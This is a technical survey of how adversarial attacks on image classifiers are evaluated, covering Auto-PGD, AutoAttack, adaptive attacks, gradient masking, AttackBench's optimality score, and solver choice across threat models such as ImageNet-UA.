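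To attack a random defence effectively, the attacker has to average gradients at every step rather than average the finished adversarial examples. Mixup inference, another random defence, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Its inventors ran several ordinary attacks and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, which worked no better than attacks that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the complete defence at every step. This lowered accuracy under attack from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

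### Too few restarts

More starting points lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on the MNIST network discussed above. The effect can be smaller on other adversarially trained networks. Doldo and colleagues gave PGD 500 steps per image and restarted it from a new random point whenever it entered a cycle. On seven CIFAR models, these restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the cycle.

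Restarts can matter much more when the loss surface is irregular. On a k-winners-take-all network, Croce and colleagues increased the runs of the gradient-free Square Attack from one to 30, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that nobody has to choose a step size. It begins with large steps, which explore the allowed set, and reduces them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps. The attack works as follows:

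1. It sets the step size to 2ε and takes an ordinary projected step from the current point x to a trial point z.
2. It adds momentum by combining this move with the previous one. The new point is P( x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − x_prev) ), where x_prev is the point before x. The momentum keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.
3. It records the point with the highest loss so far.
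4. At certain checkpoints, it decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there.
5. Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far and continues from there.

Auto-PGD's first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19% of the total, and each later one is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 41, for example, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 15 of the previous 19 steps raised the loss. A longer run explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

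Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It fell short mainly on models where a step of 2ε worked best, which suggests that those models' gradients were misleading. The average gain was modest. Depending on which of three losses was used, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the fixed-step version that most often did best.

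Doldo and colleagues dispute even this gain. In their tests, fixed-step PGD with cycle detection beat Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, sometimes by more than ten points. But Croce and Hein also tested one of these models, with the same budget and loss. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 61.5% in their tests but only to 69.4% in those by Doldo and colleagues, while the two groups' fixed-step PGD results agree to within about 0.2 points. The disagreement therefore probably comes from how the groups ran Auto-PGD, and it is weak evidence that fixed steps are better.

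### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the step size. The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − largest score of a wrong class ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

The numerator is the model's margin, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is correct and is positive when a wrong class has the highest score. If three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so DLR is still −0.5. Making a model more confident in this way therefore doesn't shrink the gradient of the loss. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change DLR either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between scores.

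The denominator also favours points where the two leading scores are close and the third is well behind. This steers the search towards changing the label. The formula needs at least three classes. For an attack aimed at a particular class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores )

Without this change, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the correct class came first and the target third.

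With Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy over the 43 models was 54.0% using cross-entropy, 49.5% using the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% using DLR. The Carlini-Wagner loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Even a good loss and step size can't help if the gradient is useless. Croce and Hein therefore combined Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

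- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD on targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original input.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) is a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat at each step. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps.
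- **Square Attack** is a random search that uses only the model's output scores. It makes one run of up to 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. On RobustBench, each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves computation on weak models. An input that survives all four requires 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries.

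Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. On 48 of 49 deterministic models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was on an MNIST defence, from 64.25% to zero. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

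For models that make random choices, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. They found lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests, by more than ten points in seven.

Four of the CIFAR-10 defences show why the combination is useful. The figures are robust accuracies, and the two middle columns are for the same Auto-PGD algorithm with different losses.

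| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

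The PGD-trained model loses only three points of accuracy, and the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on it. The Max-Mahalanobis defence replaces cross-entropy with another loss during training, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy barely works, even though the network has no robustness. The random search does better than every gradient attack against k-winners-take-all.

Ordinary PGD can still overstate the robustness of recent models. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast one-step method scored 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

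### Adaptive attacks and the limits of AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break or substantially weaken 13 published defences. The inventors of most of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had worked on an older defence. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the 13 and only partly broke two of them, including k-winners-take-all. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks broke both completely.

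AutoAttack also doesn't apply directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. One such detector adds noise to an input and rejects it if the model's scores shift in an unusual way. PGD usually raises the loss as far as it can, so its adversarial examples make the model unusually confident in the wrong label, and the detector catches them. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective, using PGD to find a perturbation that reproduced the scores of a normal image from another class. This lowered accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise lowered it to zero.

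Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace this work, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Boytsov and colleagues found such a defence while experimenting with a denoising network placed in front of an image classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate. The combined model resisted gradient attacks remarkably well, even though it is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

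The denoiser barely changes the image, so an attacker can ignore it. Boytsov and colleagues created adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passed them to the complete model. The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with classifiers trained against attacks with a budget of 2/255.

| Model with denoiser | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Attack on the classifier alone |
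|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Square Attack exposed much of the single model's weakness, but it too failed against the ensemble because of the ensemble's random choices. The ensemble's measured robust accuracy was 90.8%, far above the 71.1% that Boytsov and colleagues listed as the best RobustBench result for CIFAR-10, but its true robust accuracy was at most about 18%. They attribute the results to gradient masking, because gradient-free attacks often did better than gradient-based ones, and attacks that bypassed the denoiser did better still. They found no numerical fault that would explain the masking. AutoAttack's version for random models contains only gradient-based attacks, so a user who followed the recommendation to use it would not have run Square Attack.

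### What RobustBench uses now

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy for a model, the leaderboard shows that figure as well. Croce and colleagues generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't solve an optimisation problem while making a prediction. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The same-output rule would exclude the random ensemble with the denoiser, and the single model would trigger the warning.

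Researchers outside RobustBench also treat AutoAttack as the norm. The 2025 review of automated driving calls testing defences with it "an unwritten rule", and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adopts it as the standard. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not consider it the ultimate attack.

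## How can two attacks on the same threat model be compared fairly?

The two groups that got conflicting results for Auto-PGD had probably run it differently. To avoid such conflicts, an evaluator has to keep the allowed set fixed and change only the inner solver. Each input then has one true worst case, and the solver that comes closer to it is better. Cinà and colleagues found that in published comparisons, the models, metrics, implementations and amount of computation often change as well.

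### What should be equal

Two solvers should run under the same conditions, and the evaluator should report any difference that remains:

- Both attacks should face the same models and the same inputs, because an attack that does well on one defence may fail on another.
- They should start from the same points, either the original inputs or a shared set of random ones.
- They should maximise the same loss if the question is which update rule is better. An evaluator who compares complete attacks can let each keep its own loss, but can't then credit the result to the update rule.
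- They should have the same number of forward and backward passes, including those spent on restarts.
- They should receive the same tuning effort. An inventor who tries ten step sizes for a new attack and runs the old one with default settings is partly measuring the tuning.
- They should follow the same stopping rule, and the evaluator should keep the best point that each one finds.
- The evaluator should name the library, version and settings of each implementation.

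Many comparisons report only the number of steps, which says little about the cost. A single run of 100 PGD steps takes 200 passes, half of them forward and half backward. All the attacks in this table could go by the description "100 steps":

| Attack | Runs per image | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| One starting point | 1 | 200 |
| Five starting points | 5 | 1,000 |
| Five starting points, two step sizes | 10 | 2,000 |
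| Nine target classes | 9 | 1,800 |
| Nine target classes, five starting points | 45 | 9,000 |

An attack takes ten times as much computation if the evaluator runs it from five starting points with each of two step sizes on every image and keeps the best result. Choosing the step size once, on a few sample images, adds very little computation. The tenfold increase is an upper limit, since an attack that stops at the first error needs fewer passes on a weak model.

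The number of passes is only a rough measure of computation. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that successive steps of an attack repeat much of the same computation, so an attack that reused earlier results could need less computation per pass. Running time would reflect such savings, but it also depends on the hardware and the code. On one CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues measured 626 seconds for the original version of targeted Auto-PGD and 169 seconds for the AdvLib library's version, although the two used similar numbers of passes and were almost equally effective.

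### The five stages of AttackBench

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, applies most of these rules to gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It has five stages:

1. The researchers choose the models. They used five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including one undefended network for each dataset.
2. They run each attack on each model with a cap on the number of passes. For every image, they record the size of the smallest change that fooled the model and the passes used.
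3. For each model, they compare the attack's robustness-perturbation curve with a reference curve built from the best results of all the attacks. This gives a score called local optimality.
4. They average an attack's scores over the models to get its global optimality.
5. They rank the attacks by global optimality, separately for each distance.

The cap is 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Cinà and colleagues enforce it without editing the attacks by wrapping the model in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the cap, the program returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress. The program also stores the best adversarial example found, in case the attack returns a worse one. Every attack runs with its default settings except the Carlini-Wagner attack, which the researchers shortened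 to fit within the cap.

To find the smallest successful change with PGD and other fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues run each attack at ten different budgets per image, which leaves about 100 steps for each budget. For the l-infinity distance, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. For example, if an attack succeeds only at 5/255 and above, the search tries 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It then halves the range between the last two six times, which locates the smallest successful budget to within a sixteenth of 1/255.

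### The optimality score

A stronger attack lowers the robustness-perturbation curve and therefore reduces the area under it. The reference curve uses, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. The score compares the two areas:

local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve over the same range. An attack that finds no adversarial examples has an area of ρ · ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

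Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find adversarial examples at these distances, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.75 | 0.71 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The reference curve reaches zero at 4, so ε₀ is 4, and ρ is 1. The area is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Attack A has an area of (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75 and a score of (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.25) = 0.71. Its distance of 6 counts as 4, the same as a failure on that image.

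At a budget of 1, attack A is stronger because it leaves 75% accuracy, while attack B leaves 100%. At a budget of 2, attack B is stronger because it leaves 25%, while attack A leaves 50%. A comparison at one budget therefore depends on which budget the evaluator picks. The optimality score avoids this by covering the whole curve. Rankings of defences also depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the l2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in a ranking based on AutoAttack.

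However, this score also has a weakness, because adding a new attack can change the ranking of existing ones. Suppose a third attack fools the model on image 4 at a distance of 2.5 and finds nothing better on the other images. Then ε₀ falls to 2.5, attack A's score rises to 0.80, and attack B's falls to 0.60, which reverses their order. Even in a benchmark with thousands of images, the single hardest image sets ε₀. Cinà and colleagues recalculate all scores whenever an attack is added. This requires no reruns, but scores from different dates aren't comparable.

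### Scale and rankings

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. They report 815 experiments, as does the AttackBench website. The breakdown in the conference version accounts for 510 experiments from running 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and 140 from running 35 on four ImageNet models, which adds up to 650 and leaves 165 unexplained.

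The table shows the highest global optimality for each distance, in percent. The l0 distance is the number of coordinates that the attacker changes.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 |
| l2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| l-infinity | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. Auto-PGD works with a fixed budget but still did very well when combined with the search over budgets. No attack reached 100% for any distance, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found.

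Ordinary PGD came fourth on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity with 93.2%, just behind the older basic iterative method at 94.6%. The one-step FGSM scored 62.9%. Targeted Auto-PGD won with less computation than PGD, averaging 1,213 passes per image compared with 1,990. Cinà and colleagues observe that no top-ranked attack uses a fixed step size and conclude that reducing the step size during the run helps. The benchmark supports this only indirectly, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

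### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's name turned out to be a poor guide to its strength. The next table, from the extended version of the work, shows results for l2 PGD on a CIFAR-10 model trained adversarially with extra generated data. The success rate is the share of images the model gets wrong when the size of the change is unlimited.

| Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Success rate | Local optimality |
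|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchAttacks | 1,000 | 990 | 100% | 94.9% |
| ART | 1,010 | 980 | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| FoolBox | 1,000 | 990 | 100% | 86.4% |
| DeepRobust | 1,005 | 657 | 9.5% | 67.6% |
| AdvLib | 999 | 989 | 100% | 29.4% |

The TorchAttacks and AdvLib versions used almost the same number of passes, and both eventually fooled the model on every image, but AdvLib's needed much larger changes. Different default settings, such as the step size, are a likely cause. AdvLib's l-infinity version of PGD was the best of those tested on CIFAR-10, so the library isn't weak in general.

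Cinà and colleagues traced some other differences to particular settings. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while ART's version scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default, and the original from one. At 200 passes per run, five runs can use 1,000 passes on a single budget, so the cap may end the search after two of the ten budgets. ART's low score therefore doesn't mean its code is wrong, and the extra restarts might even help an evaluator who tests only one budget.

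On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 97% under l-infinity, while the original scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default, whereas the original used cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the original scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and of FAB compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so they reach the cap after fewer steps.

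The researchers also report five programming errors. The conference version describes three:

- The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which searches along the decision boundary, crashes if its starting points don't all fool the model.
- TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- FoolBox's l0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, crashes during the projection.

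The extended version also reports a crash in TorchAttacks' l1 version of FAB. Its fifth item is really a missing feature, since ART offers no untargeted version of an attack called JSMA.

An attack that runs without errors but finds nothing makes the model look robust, and this is harder to notice than a crash. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD did this on the model in the table above. It made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its 7.6% success rate came from images that the model misclassifies anyway. By the formula, its local optimality should be zero, yet the published score is 70.9%, higher than the 68.5% for AdvLib's PDPGD, which fooled the model on every image. DeepRobust's 67.6% is suspicious for the same reason. Scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable, so it helps to check the success rate first.

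### The reference, the models and the cap

The reference curve is only the best solution known. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, an attack can score 100% and still be far from the true worst case. The optimality score therefore can't measure the optimisation gap, although a low score does prove that the attack missed better solutions.

This problem is probably worst for the k-winners-take-all network, which Cinà and colleagues included to test attacks on masked gradients. Their benchmark contains no gradient-free attacks, but in the AutoAttack tests described above, a random search found more errors on such a network than any gradient attack. The network also strongly affects the ranking. Under l2, AdvLib's version of FAB scored 1.2% on it and between 86% and 98% on the other four CIFAR-10 models, for an average of 75.4%. Without this network, the average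 would be 94.0%, ahead of the original Auto-PGD at 92.9%. Anyone testing an ordinary adversarially trained model should look at the scores on similar models before relying on the overall ranking.

The cap can also determine which attack scores better. An attack that improves quickly and then stalls may beat one that starts slowly but would eventually find smaller changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack is an extreme case. Its inventors used up to 200,000 gradients per image in their own experiments, while AttackBench allows about 1,000, so its AttackBench score shows what it can do with a small fraction of that computation. Comparing attacks at several caps would reveal such differences, and it need not require extra runs if each run records the smallest distance at regular intervals, as Scionis and colleagues do after every ten passes.

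Attacks can also overfit to public benchmarks. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tune an attack to their published models and images, or even store the answers in the code. They suggest a hidden test set as a check.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Converting the results of both kinds of attack into distances makes them comparable, but it favours minimum-norm attacks. These can use all 1,000 steps in one continuous search, while PGD has to restart at each new budget with about 100 steps. Also, if PGD happens to fail at 6/255 on an image it could have successfully attacked at 5/255, the search tries only larger budgets from then on and misses the smaller one.

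An evaluator who wants the robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 can give PGD all 1,000 steps at that budget. A minimum-norm attack may use some of its steps to reduce the distance of an adversarial example from 7/255 to 3/255, which doesn't change the accuracy at 8/255. The global ranking therefore doesn't show which attack would leave the lowest accuracy at 8/255 with the same 2,000 passes. To find out, the evaluator has to run both attacks with 2,000 passes and count the minimum-norm attack as successful whenever its distance is at most 8/255. For a full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, the minimum-norm attack has the advantage because one run covers every budget.

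### The strongest result at any cost

Someone testing whether a defence works has little reason to stop after 2,000 passes. Every valid adversarial example lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, however long it took to find. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. It measures the robust accuracy that remains for each defence and places no limit on failed attempts, running time or computing costs.

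Equal compute matters when the aim is to choose an algorithm. For adversarial training and routine tests of many models, a solver that finds strong examples in few passes is valuable even if a slower one would eventually do better. But anyone who claims that a defence is robust should count an input as broken if any known attack succeeds on it, including attacks designed for that defence. They should still report the compute used so that others can repeat the test.

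Allowing unlimited effort makes defences harder to rank. If one defence has faced a week of specialised attacks and another only 100 steps of PGD, both results are valid upper bounds on true robust accuracy, but the second is probably much looser. A ranking needs comparable effort against each defence, which may require different attacks if the defences work in different ways.

### Later additions to AttackBench

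A short follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Evaluators*, repeats the case for equal budgets and adds no new attacks. Scionis and colleagues (2026) object that AttackBench evaluates each attack alone, although different attacks often succeed on different images. They also object that it gives every attack the same number of passes, although some stop improving after 100 or 200.

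Scionis and colleagues therefore build ensembles of attacks with a fixed total number of passes. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that raises the average optimality most per added pass. The pool includes a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, which shrinks the perturbation budget when the attack succeeds and expands it when the attack fails, all within a single run. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

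With 4,000 passes per image, Scionis and colleagues' l1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight of the 13 models. With 12,000 passes, it did so on all 13, the l2 ensemble on 12 and the l-infinity ensemble on ten. These comparisons use optimality over the whole curve. Because AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, the team ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results to get its curve.

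The differences under l-infinity were all smaller than one percentage point. The comparison slightly favours the ensembles because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do, and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. If only AutoAttack finds a smaller adversarial change for some image, the reference curve doesn't include it.

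## Should a new threat model be attacked with the same solver as the old one?

When two attacks search the same set of allowed perturbations, the one that leaves the network with lower accuracy is better. This doesn't hold when the sets differ. Suppose a network keeps more of its accuracy when the attacker can rotate images than when the attacker can change pixels within an l-infinity budget. Rotations may harm the network less, or the solver may be worse at finding the harmful ones.

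### Separating the threat model from the solver

By the definition of the optimisation gap,

measured robust accuracy = true worst-case accuracy + optimisation gap

Both terms on the right depend on the model and the allowed set, and the gap also depends on the solver. The table gives invented figures for one model and two allowed sets, P and Q.

| Allowed set | True worst-case accuracy | Optimisation gap | Measured accuracy |
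|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 5 points | 35% |
| Q | 20% | 40 points | 60% |

An evaluator sees only the last column and would call Q the milder threat by 25 points, although it is harsher by ten. Subtracting one row from the other gives

60 − 35 = (20 − 30) + (40 − 5)

The first bracket is the difference between the threat models, and the second is the difference between the gaps. The comparison is accurate if the gaps are equal, even if they are large. If the gap were 15 points for both sets, the measured figures would be 45% and 35%. Both would be 15 points too high, but the 10-point difference between them would be correct.

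### The case for one solver

Gaps can differ because one set is harder to search, or because the evaluator used a better loss, a better step rule or more computation on one of the sets. Nobody can remove the first cause, but running the same solver on both sets removes the others. If the evaluator runs 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD on P and 50 steps of a new attack on Q, higher accuracy on Q could come from any of these causes or from Q being milder. If the evaluator runs 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD on both, the only remaining explanations are that Q is milder or that Auto-PGD searches it less well.

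The projection has to change with the threat model because the set of allowed perturbations has a different shape. Keeping the same numerical step size would also be a poor match, since a step of 0.01 is about a third of an l-infinity budget of 8/255 but only a fiftieth of an l2 budget of 0.5. It makes more sense to keep the rule that sets the step size, such as Auto-PGD's. The loss, the number of passes, the restarts and the rule for keeping the best point can stay the same.

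On the linear model from the first section, PGD with this recipe finds the true worst case in both the square and the disc, so both gaps are zero. On a neural network, the two gaps may differ even when the same recipe is used for both.

### Eight attacks and two solvers in ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presented ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for robustness to attacks that a model was not trained on. The first version had eight attacks. Three used the l-infinity, l2 and l1 distances, and the others warped the image, altered its JPEG-compressed form, or added simulated fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The team ran them on 48 adversarially trained models, using 100 of the ImageNet classes.

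For l-infinity and l2, the team used PGD from random starting points. For l1 they used Frank-Wolfe, which avoids projection by moving towards allowed points that maximise a linear approximation of the loss. They chose it because they considered it complicated to project onto the l1 set, which is a diamond cut off by the limits on pixel values. Any comparison between l1 and the other two distances therefore changes both the allowed set and the solver.

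*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) soon removed the reason for using Frank-Wolfe by showing that the exact projection onto this cut-off diamond is computationally feasible. It also found that earlier versions of l1 PGD overestimated robustness because they ignored the pixel limits. The Frank-Wolfe attack in ImageNet-UA did respect those limits, so this finding doesn't prove that it was weak. But evaluators can now use PGD for all three distances.

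Budgets measured in different distances have no common unit, so the team calibrated them. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the method, recommends starting with the widest range of budgets at which people can still recognise the images. The evaluator then adjusts the range by attacking adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the team kept doubling the budget until such a model's accuracy fell below 40%. They chose six budgets for each attack. OpenAI warns that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions.

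The comparison still depends on the solver after calibration. With a weak solver, the adversarially trained model's accuracy falls more slowly, so the doubling continues for longer and the attack gets larger budgets. This partly compensates for the weak solver, but it equalizes only the measured difficulty, and the attacks' true worst cases may still differ.

### Normalising by adversarially trained accuracy

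The first version of ImageNet-UA scored models by Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR = 100 × (sum of the tested model's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the reference accuracies at the same budgets)

The reference accuracy at each budget comes from adversarial training against the same attack. A score near 100 means the tested model does about as well as a model whose trainers knew the attack in advance. The table shows the reference accuracies for three distances and the scores of an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

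| Distance | Solver | Reference accuracy, smallest budget | Reference accuracy, largest budget | Average over six budgets | UAR of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | PGD | 84.6% | 12.9% | 60.5% | 2.7 |
| l2 | PGD | 85.0% | 19.9% | 66.6% | 6.6 |
| l1 | Frank-Wolfe | 84.4% | 36.1% | 67.5% | 20.1 |

The undefended network's l1 score is about seven times its l-infinity score. The network may be more robust to l1 changes at these budgets, or Frank-Wolfe may have missed more errors than PGD. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Repeating the evaluation with 50 steps instead of 200 made only minor differences, but a weak attack can also level off early, so this result does little to explain the gap.

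Although the same solver produced both figures, dividing by the reference accuracy cancels the solver's weakness only if that weakness raises both accuracies by the same proportion. Suppose the tested model's true accuracy is 20% and the reference model's is 40%, so the correct score is 50.

| Gap on the tested model | Gap on the reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 50 |
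| 10 points | 20 points | 50 |
| 20 points | 20 points | 67 |
| 40 points | 5 points | 133 |

Even equal gaps, which would cancel in a subtraction, distort the ratio. The case in the last row could occur if the tested model masks its gradients and the reference model doesn't. If the tested model's true accuracy is zero, any gap on it produces a positive score, whatever the gap on the reference model.

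The solver also affects the reference model, because it generates the training examples. A weak solver may produce a less robust reference model, which lowers the denominator of UAR, but the same weakness in the evaluation raises the denominator, so the net effect could go either way. The overall score averages UAR over the six attacks other than l-infinity and l2, so an error in the l1 score also affects the overall score. If the undefended network's l1 score were 6.6, the same as its l2 score, its overall score would fall from 13.2 to 11.0.

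Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) use a similar ratio in *MultiRobustBench*, which tests 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy any model could achieve under it, which they approximate through adversarial training. The limits of normalisation apply here too. However, one of their main findings is that every model did worse than random guessing in its worst case over the attacks, and this does not depend on strong solvers, because weak solvers can only raise measured accuracy.

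### PGD throughout, tuned for each attack

Kaufmann and colleagues later rebuilt ImageNet-UA with 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and based the main score on eight. Every attack now uses PGD to change a set of control variables rather than the pixels directly. In one attack, for example, these variables are the inputs to a wood-grain pattern laid over the image. The budget limits the l-infinity or l2 size of these variables, so the projection is always simple.

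The settings still differ between attacks. The team searched for the most effective step size for each attack, and the eight main attacks run for 80 to 100 steps. The attacks therefore share one algorithm, tuned separately for each allowed set, which is probably fairer than giving them all the same step size. The new score, UA2, is the average of the accuracies under the eight attacks, with no division by a reference model.

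Using PGD for every attack avoids mixing solvers, but PGD's strength still varies between models. The team checked this by attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a version of DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, under the l-infinity distance with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | With targeted Auto-PGD added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
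| DINOv2, large | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

PGD overestimates accuracy by exactly 15.3 points on DINOv2, since the true accuracy can't be below zero, and by at least 5.1 points on the ResNet-50. DINOv2 also had the highest UA2 in the team's main comparison, at 27.7%. Its accuracy under the JPEG attack was 14.3%, while other networks without adversarial training scored close to zero. That JPEG result looks much like the false l-infinity result. If a stronger solver reduced it to zero, DINOv2's UA2 would fall to 25.9%, almost level with the 25.8% of an adversarially trained vision transformer.

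The team also repeated the evaluation of two ResNet-50 models with five random seeds, and UA2 varied by only about a tenth of a point. But a solver can miss the same errors every time, so consistent results don't show that the gap is small.

### Changing only the projection

In a cleaner comparison from October 2026, *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether l1 attacks still work when no single coordinate may change very much. Without such a limit, an attacker may use much of the l1 budget on a few coordinates. They kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to each coordinate at values from 64/255 down to 2/255.

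Each tighter cap gives a smaller allowed set that lies inside the larger ones. With Auto-PGD, the researchers changed only the projection. They kept the same loss, gradient computation, rule for reducing the step size, method of choosing the best point, images and random seeds. Each run had 100 steps and no restarts. They confirmed that their projection routine agrees with the standard l1 projection when the cap has no effect.

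Shirian and colleagues tested a second l1 attack, SLIDE, in a less controlled comparison. The uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection routine while the capped runs used the exact one, so a change in SLIDE's success rate could come from the cap or from the routine. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

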